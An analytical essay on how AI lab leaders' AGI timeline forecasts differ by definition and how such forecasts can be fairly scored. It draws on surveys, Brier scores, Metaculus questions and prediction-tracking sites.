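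Amodei had also said in Paris that he would consider his timeline on track if AI was raising the productivity of AI development by 50% or even 100% by the end of 2025. If the effect was much smaller, he would move towards Hassabis's view. He gave no such figure at Davos, but said some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote code themselves.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate is close to the effect Amodei described, though it came almost a year after his deadline and measures something slightly different. On the question Amodei thought decisive, events have been closer to his expectations than to Hassabis's.

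### Splitting the gap

To find out how much of the gap comes from the definitions, an interviewer could ask each man for a date under the other's definition. Suppose they gave these answers, which are invented:

| | Powerful AI | Hassabis's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei expects** | 2028 | 2029 |
| **Hassabis expects** | 2029 | 2031 |

The public would normally hear only Amodei's 2028 and Hassabis's 2031, which are three years apart. Hassabis expects AGI, as he defines it, to arrive two years after powerful AI, so by his forecast two of those three years come from the difference in definitions. Amodei expects it to arrive one year after powerful AI, so by his forecast the definitions account for only one year.

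The answers differ because someone who expects faster progress also expects less time between AI meeting one definition of AGI and the next. If AI soon takes over the work of improving AI, it may meet every definition within months, and it will hardly matter which one a speaker had in mind. If progress is slow, it could meet them many years apart. So there may be no single correct answer to how much of the gap between two leaders' dates comes from their definitions.

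Amodei and Hassabis disagree about one prediction that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. Amodei has predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, and he stood by this at Davos. Hassabis told Bloomberg that his own view "would be a lot longer", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). He argued that an AI that is good at 95% of a task still needs a person to watch it. Their disagreement is partly about how employers will behave.

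### The nesting rule

Logic can settle some comparisons without another interview. Suppose every system that meets definition A also meets definition B. When the first A system appears, a B system exists too, so B cannot arrive later than A. It follows that the probability of A by any year *t* cannot exceed the probability of B by that year:

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*)

An AI that outperforms people at all office jobs also outperforms them at most office jobs. Anyone who sees a 50% chance of the first kind of AI by 2030 must therefore see at least a 50% chance of the second by then.

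The rule applies to one person's beliefs, but it can also show when two people disagree about timing and not just definitions. If one leader expects the harder threshold in 2028 and another expects the easier one in 2031, their definitions can't explain the gap, because the first leader must also expect the easier threshold by 2028. If the harder threshold has the later date, their definitions might explain the whole gap.

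Both forecasts must also treat unreleased systems the same way. A lab could have an internal system that meets definition A in 2027 without a product that meets definition B going on sale that year.

The rule would be very useful if the leaders' definitions formed a ladder, but they don't:

| A system that meets | Must it also meet | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | The Charter's definition | Only if most valuable work can be done through a computer |
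| The Charter's definition | Powerful AI | No. It could beat ordinary employees at most jobs and be no match for a laureate |
| Powerful AI | Hassabis's definition | No. It might be unable to keep learning |
| Hassabis's definition | Powerful AI | No. It could be a single copy that thinks at human speed |
| Hassabis's definition | The Charter's definition | Very nearly, if it includes physical skill |
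| The Charter's definition | Hassabis's definition | No. It could do most jobs and never invent a theory |

Amodei's "powerful AI" and Hassabis's AGI each have a requirement the other lacks. Amodei's definition requires millions of fast copies, while Hassabis's requires every human capability, including those that matter little for curing diseases. A predicted date for one therefore doesn't set an earliest or latest date for the other.

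Whether powerful AI meets the Charter's definition depends on the economy as well as the AI. The same system could qualify in a country of programmers and accountants but not in a country of farmers.

### The comparisons that survive

If Hassabis's definition includes physical skill, an AI that meets it would almost certainly meet the Charter's too. An AI with the best abilities of every human should outperform people at most paid work unless it costs too much to run. So if his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade applies to that version, he should give the Charter's AGI at least a 50% chance by then. But he gave the same figure in Paris without mentioning robots, so it may cover only cognitive skill.

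Amodei and Hassabis can also be compared on an easier threshold that the systems they each describe would pass, such as an AI that does most computer-based jobs better than the typical employee. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was about 50% for powerful AI within one to three years, so he should give this easier system at least 50% by early 2029. Hassabis should give it at least 50% by the end of the decade. These are only minimum probabilities, and both men might privately expect such a system in 2027, so this comparison can't show that they disagree about it.

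The same problem arises in reverse with a harder threshold, such as a system that meets both definitions. Each man's forecast then gives only an upper limit on how likely he thinks such a system is by a given date, and both might think it very unlikely before 2040.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts Amodei, Hassabis and many other forecasters on a single chart. The title uses "all" cognitive labour, but the caption uses "most", which is an easier threshold. The chart is useful for seeing who is broadly optimistic, but not for measuring a difference of a year or two between Amodei and Hassabis, because neither has defined his target as the automation of cognitive labour.

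### When the wording moves the date by 69 years

Even when one definition seems to contain the other, forecasters may not follow the rule. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Of those reached, 15% (2,778) replied.

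The survey had two questions about AI that outperforms people at everything:

- **High-level machine intelligence** arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast reached 50% in 2047.
- **Full automation of labour** arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The forecast reached 50% in 2116.

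For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. By the nesting rule, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers surveyed put it 69 years later.

Both dates come from averaged forecasts, so neither is a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average crossed 50%. They had 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap does not mean that any individual contradicted himself. Because the questions were assigned at random, a difference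 between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

The gap also appeared in two earlier surveys, according to the journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In 2016 the forecasts were 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164.

Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap," but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make full automation seem further off than reading the phrase "every task" does. Respondents may also have pictured physical work more readily when they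 thought about occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

The form of the question affected forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and their forecast reached 50% in 17 years. The other half gave the probability for fixed future years, and their forecast reached 50% in 34 years. Interviewers regularly mix these forms. Hassabis often gives a probability by a fixed date, while Amodei often gives a number of years, so some of the gap between them could come from the form of their answers. Nobody has tested this on lab leaders, who have thought about the question far more than most survey respondents.

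Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that the large effect of question wording on the answers is a reason to doubt the accuracy of any single date.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the answers hides the conflict between them, but the range is less misleading than quoting 2047 alone.

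Definitions also change when other people repeat a survey's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey asked about AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A reader of the review would think that researchers' 2047 forecast was for a much less capable system than the one the survey described.

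### A newer and tighter question

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel survey from April and May of that year, defines AGI much more carefully. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it doesn't change over time.

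The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other forecasting questions, said 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is easy to misquote. As an approximation, multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). A footnote in the post defines the same milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is stricter than beating the 90th percentile.

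These experts and Amodei disagree about how fast AI will progress. Powerful AI is more capable than the panel's AGI at work done on a computer, so it should meet the panel's definition if a lab sold it at a reasonable price. Yet Amodei gave about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2029, while the experts gave about a 20% chance of the panel's AGI by 2039. The need for a majority of the panel to agree might add a few years, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

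Recent experience favours Amodei's side. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated that progress, while AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, twenty years before their date for AGI. This order is consistent with the nesting rule, since a system that outperforms nearly all professional programmers should manage such tasks. They can therefore seem to expect dramatic progress within four years or within 25, depending on which answer a journalist quotes.

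Some forecasts can't be compared because they don't define AGI. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its latest list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define the term. Altman's forecast to Heath in TIME has a similar problem. If OpenAI announces in December that it has AGI, Amodei and Hassabis could both accept that Altman is sincere in calling it AGI without changing their own dates.

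The table lists the three leaders' 2026 forecasts side by side, with "not stated" for anything the speaker left out of the forecast itself. Even the dates that look closest, Amodei's from February and Hassabis's from October, are for different systems.

| Speaker and occasion | What has to arrive | Date | Probability | Internal or released | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, TIME, August | A system he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Not stated | Internal | Not stated |
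| Amodei, Davos, January | AI better than humans at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer | "Might"; no figure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei, Patel's podcast, February | A country of geniuses in a data centre | One to three years; within ten years | About 50%; 90% | Not stated | No body, but can operate robots, according to his essays |
| Hassabis, Davos, January | All human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | 50% for the end of the decade; none for the range | Not stated | Included |
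| Hassabis, Wall Street Journal, October | The full range of human cognition | Two to three years | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

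## How can an old forecast be scored when its key term has changed?

The fairest way to score an old forecast is to apply the definition its speaker was using at the time. The lab leaders seldom gave a complete definition, so most of their forecasts can be defensibly scored in more than one way, and some can't be defensibly scored at all.

### What a scorer needs

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a deadline, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came close to supplying all four in May 2026. Axios reported that he put the odds at 60% or higher that some AI model would fully train the next one before 2029. But it is unclear whether a model would have "fully" trained the next one if people at the lab still approved the budget or restarted a run that crashed.

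Forecasters use a clairvoyance test to catch ambiguous forecasts. A forecast passes if someone who knew every fact about the world, including what is running on the labs' private computers, could say whether it came true without asking the forecaster any questions. A forecast that a named model, in a named harness, will score above 90% on a named benchmark by a given day would pass. "AGI by 2030" fails because knowing everything about a system wouldn't tell that person what the speaker meant by AGI.

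### One forecast, two scores

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The formula rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks the true chance is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest, and so best, when p equals q, which means that overstating or understating her confidence worsens her score on average.

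Suppose a leader said in 2023 that there was a 90% chance of AGI by a date that has since passed. The same forecast and the same facts give very different scores depending on how "AGI" is read. On a lenient reading, the event happened, and the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, which is almost perfect. On a strict reading, it didn't happen, and the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is very poor.

The difference between the two scores is p² − (1 − p)², or 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for a 90% forecast, 0.2 for a 60% forecast and 0 for a 50% forecast. A vague definition therefore distorts the scores of confident forecasters most. Hassabis's "50% by 2030" will score 0.25 however anyone defines AGI. This protects him from unfair grading, but it also means we can't tell from the score whether he knew more than someone tossing a coin.

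### Splitting a change of date

A scorer comparing two forecasts by the same person has to separate a change in outlook from a change in definition. Suppose a leader said in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 2033. In 2026 she says 2030, but she now uses a stricter definition. Under her old definition, she would say 2027.

| When she is asked | Old definition | Stricter definition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2033 | Nobody asked |
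| 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |

Her stated date has moved three years earlier, from 2033 to 2030. Under the old definition, it would have moved six years earlier, to 2027, but the new definition added three years. Someone who compared only the two public dates would see just half of how much more optimistic she had become.

Interviews usually reveal only the sum of the two changes. The interviewer asks for a date, hears "2030" and moves on, so nobody learns about 2027. A leader whose outlook hadn't changed but who had picked an easier target could have given the same public dates. To distinguish the two cases, the interviewer would have to ask, "What date would you give now if AGI still meant what you meant by it in 2023?"

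The table's empty cell, her 2023 forecast under the stricter definition, also matters. Suppose it would have been 2039. Under that definition, her outlook moved nine years earlier, while the change of definition moved her date six years later. The calculation is correct with either definition held fixed, so anyone who publishes such a split should say which one they used. Scoring an old forecast requires the old definition.

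### An hour's conversation

In August 2023, Amodei estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that within two or three years a model could seem well educated over an hour's conversation. This forecast is easier to score than most because people could test it themselves. The deadline was August 2025 for two years, or August 2026 for three.

Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that his forecast had been right. But Patel remembered it as saying that such a system would be hard to tell apart from an educated person, which is a stricter standard, because a model can come across as well educated without being mistaken for a person. The forecast seems correct as Amodei worded it, but whether it holds in Patel's version depends on who is asking the questions, because a judge trying to expose the machine will notice things that a friendly interviewer won't.

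Scoring the forecast also requires a probability, and Amodei said only "could". He came closest to giving a number about 15 minutes later, when he was discussing his warnings that models might become dangerous in two or three years. He said he wouldn't call it 100% and added, "It could be 50-50." If he would have given the same odds for the conversation, his score is 0.25 on either reading of the wording.

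### 90% of the code

Forecasts that don't mention AGI can also have this problem. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Graders still disagree about this forecast, even though it has a number, a deadline and a fairly ordinary noun, "code".

AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, lists Amodei's forecast about AI-written code as missed. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, calls it "False in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines of code isn't a relevant measure. Amodei told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers.

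Most of the disagreement is about whose code he meant. He may well have been right about the code written at Anthropic, but he was almost certainly wrong about the world's code, which is the more natural reading of a public prediction that named no company. His complaint about the engineers is fair, though. Taylor seems to use "relevant sense" to mean that AI had made programmers much more productive, which wasn't part of the prediction.

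Amodei also recalled making the prediction eight or nine months before the February 2026 interview, but he had made it about eleven months before. Counting from the date he recalled would move the deadline two or three months later, to November or December 2025.

### Powerful AI, property by property

Anthropic made a firmer prediction than its chief executive had. In March 2025 the company published recommendations for the American government's AI plan, which said "we expect" powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at an AI safety organisation, tried to turn this into something that could fail. It proposed that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

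- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would have done it;
- do virtually all the scientific research that can be done remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance of coming true and, for lack of a better estimate, assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. These probabilities can be used to score the prediction. Anthropic scores 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time, while Redwood Research scores 0.0036 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

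Amodei's list of properties also allows a provisional check now. The table compares each property with the public evidence from early December 2026.

| Property | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Met in mathematics: AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had left unsolved | Not shown in most fields, and there is no agreed test for an extremely good novel |
| Interfaces | Met: models use a screen, mouse and keyboard | Not met: GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test, and the bar is the most capable humans |
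| Autonomy | Met for tasks of several hours | Not shown for weeks of work without help |
| No body | Met: models run on computers and can direct equipment | Depends on how well the model must control the equipment |
| Copies and speed | Speed met since 2024 | Outsiders can't count the copies a lab could run |
| Cooperation | Met: agents start other agents and divide the work | No level specified |

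A generous scorer could count nearly every row as met, while a strict one would reject the first. The definition also requires one system to have all the properties, whereas this evidence comes from several models. On the strict reading, powerful AI hadn't publicly arrived by early December 2026. The forecast hadn't missed yet, because "early 2027" was still to come.

Redwood Research also worked out the interim progress that Anthropic's forecast implied. By September 2026, AI would be making research engineers about five times as fast, and it would usually succeed at internal engineering tasks that take people many months. Publicly reported progress looks slower. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled in speed, though this is a different measure, since engineers can speed up far more than the research they support.

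However, progress has probably been faster than Redwood Research expected. Redwood extrapolated METR's trend to predict that AI would complete tasks of about 16 hours, with 50% success, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by the spring. An early check can therefore provide evidence against both sides' forecasts, which a single verdict in July 2027 would miss.

### When "could" rules out a score

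Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but in the document it sent to the government it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The two claims sound alike, yet only the first can be proved wrong. Even if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, it will still be true that, as far as anyone knew in 2025, it could have come sooner.

A statement that something "could" happen can't be scored when no outcome would count against it. A reader can guess what probability "could" stands for, but the score then depends on the guess. If "could" means 5% and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0025. If it means 60%, the score is 0.36. Amodei's first essay has this problem because it says "could come as early as 2026". That was a reasonable thing to write, but he can't claim it as a success if he turns out to be right, because no outcome would have counted as a miss.

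The wording around the key term sometimes makes a forecast easier to score. In a statement in early 2025, Amodei wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The part outside the brackets can't be scored, but the part inside gives a deadline and a rough probability, say 95%. If AI doesn't fit that description by the end of 2030, the forecast will score about 0.90.

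### A system Altman would call AGI

In August 2026, Altman told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. This forecast may pass the clairvoyance test, because someone who knew everything would know what Altman was thinking on 31 December. In practice only Altman would know, since he could believe OpenAI has AGI and not say so, or announce it without quite believing it.

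Outsiders can check only whether he says so. The forecasting site Metaculus used this approach when it asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. The question resolved "no", and presumably nobody needed to argue about what AGI means, because the question concerned only what the company would claim.

Scoring Altman's forecast the same way would give a clear verdict on 1 January 2027, but that verdict would mean little. He decides whether to make the announcement, so the forecast is closer to a promise than a prediction. A stricter scorer could ask whether the system met the Charter's definition, which would at least assess the AI itself. But Altman didn't mention the Charter to TIME, and it would be unfair to hold him to a definition he may not have had in mind. He also gave no probability.

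### The research intern

OpenAI has graded one of its own predictions. In October 2025, Altman said on a livestream that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met that goal.

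OpenAI defined a "research intern" as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern,' and Graded Its Own Work* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. It also pointed out that the qualifications matter a lot, because they mean that somebody else defines the task, a person directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months.

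The evidence shows more clearly how heavily OpenAI uses its agents than what they can do. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on dead ends.

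OpenAI's figures on success are more useful. Success rates, as judged by an automated classifier, generally rose from January to July for tasks of several lengths. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

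Needing help isn't necessarily a failure, because human interns need it too. OpenAI's definition allows for help with the phrase "under human direction", so the goal was probably met on that definition. On a stricter reading, an intern should be able to complete a task of several days with a usable result most of the time, and OpenAI's published figures don't establish that.

The word "intern" can also describe much weaker systems. When Patel asked in 2023 what salary Claude would be worth as an employee, Amodei answered that it felt "like an intern in most areas". OpenAI set its intern goal two years later, and by that standard Claude had already met it.

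### Two questions that kept their definitions

Metaculus instead fixed its criteria years ahead. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) concerns a single system that can do several things a typical graduate would find easy. According to The Decoder, it must solve the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. It must also be able to explain what it is doing and pass a Turing test.

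A companion question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), sets a higher bar because its tasks can be ones that only some humans can do. One is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio in which the judges try to expose the machine, according to Manifold's copy of the question (*When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*).

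The forecasts have moved a good deal, even though the definitions have not:

| When | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

These changes come much closer to reflecting changes in outlook alone than anything in the interviews, although new people join and may read the criteria differently. The median for general AI moved about three years later during 2025 and then most of the way back in 2026. Hassabis's forecasts moved in much the same way. This is some evidence that he was responding to the same news as everyone else, and that adding physical intelligence to his definition explains less of the movement than it might seem to.

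The latest figures are also very uncertain. For general AI, the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The figures may not be entirely consistent either. Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. That would put it in January 2030, ten months before their median for general AI. This may mean little, because medians don't add up exactly and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But it suggests that even careful forecasters don't always check one definition against another.

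Fixed criteria have critics too. The Decoder reported that the median forecast for weakly general AI had once moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, but the question was still open after January 2026. One person betting on a related market at Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, bet against its arrival by the end of 2025 because of the requirements for a single system and for playing Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game. A model could thus be far better than a graduate at nearly everything and still not qualify until someone tested it on that game.

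That market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, tried to avoid the problem by letting "industry experts" decide. Another trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* criticizes the harder question too, since a rigid model that can't develop new abilities might pass it. A handful of traders put the chance that the harder question is too weak at 76%. But the market's creator resolves it using Altman's criterion, by judging whether they themselves feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

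A criterion that anyone can check may turn out to measure the wrong thing, but a judgement about the right thing depends on who makes it, and this trade-off seems unavoidable. The first problem is less serious for scoring, because everyone can at least see what the forecast was about.

### Who keeps the records

A few projects log what the leaders have predicted. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed eleven forecasts, each with a stated grading rule, archived evidence and a history of changes to the verdict. It had settled five and counted one as a hit. That was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Amodei's prediction about code and Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years was still pending.

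A record of one in five is very weak evidence about the leaders, partly because the sample is tiny and the site picks the "loudest" predictions. Altman's prediction is also hard to count as a miss, since he wrote only that agents might join the workforce. Hassabis has given at least three different ranges since January 2025, so his grade will depend on which one the site logged.

Grading rules can also change which claim gets tested. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists went up. That increase is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it doesn't measure how well AI reads scans, which is what he forecast. Two AI models independently agreed with the verdict, but their agreement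 doesn't help if the rule tests the wrong claim.

Taylor's review covers far more people, including all three chief executives. Taylor acknowledges a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most. Taylor also considers "AGI" an increasingly less useful term and prefers predictions that spell out what will happen. Taylor rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false", with the caveat that uneven abilities make it difficult to judge, while the Ledger marks it only as "missed".

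Other logs are useful mainly for their methods. AI Prophecy Index follows researchers such as Ajeya Cotra and doesn't appear to feature the lab chiefs. The State of AI Report grades its own annual predictions and publishes two scores for the 69 it has settled, 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay predicting AGI by 2027, lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict. None of the logs that include the leaders seems to publish both kinds of score or list such evidence for them, though both methods would be easy to copy.

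### A procedure

A scorer who wants to be fair to a leader can follow four steps:

1. **Record the exact words.** Include the date, the question and every "could" or "probably", and take them from a recording or transcript. Speakers' memories of their own forecasts aren't reliable enough.
2. **Freeze the definition used that day.** If the speaker didn't give one, use what he had said before then, and ignore anything he said later.
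3. **Score strict and lenient readings separately.** Write both down before looking at the evidence, along with what would change each verdict.
4. **Report the range.** Don't average it. The midpoint of 0.01 and 0.81 is 0.41, which is wrong on both readings.

A statement Amodei made in 2025 can be scored this way. Taylor quotes him as saying it was "quite likely" that AI would beat nearly everyone at nearly every task within the next two to three years, which puts the latest deadline at 2028. In the same sentence, he described this AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Beating nearly everyone at nearly every task can serve as the lenient reading of his forecast, and the country of geniuses as the strict one. "Quite likely" could mean any probability from 65% to 90%.

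If both thresholds are met in time, the forecast will score between 0.01 and 0.12. If neither is, it will score between 0.42 and 0.81. If AI is better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2028 but there is still no "country of geniuses", the score should be reported as the whole range from 0.01 to 0.81, which is too wide to show whether the forecaster was any good.
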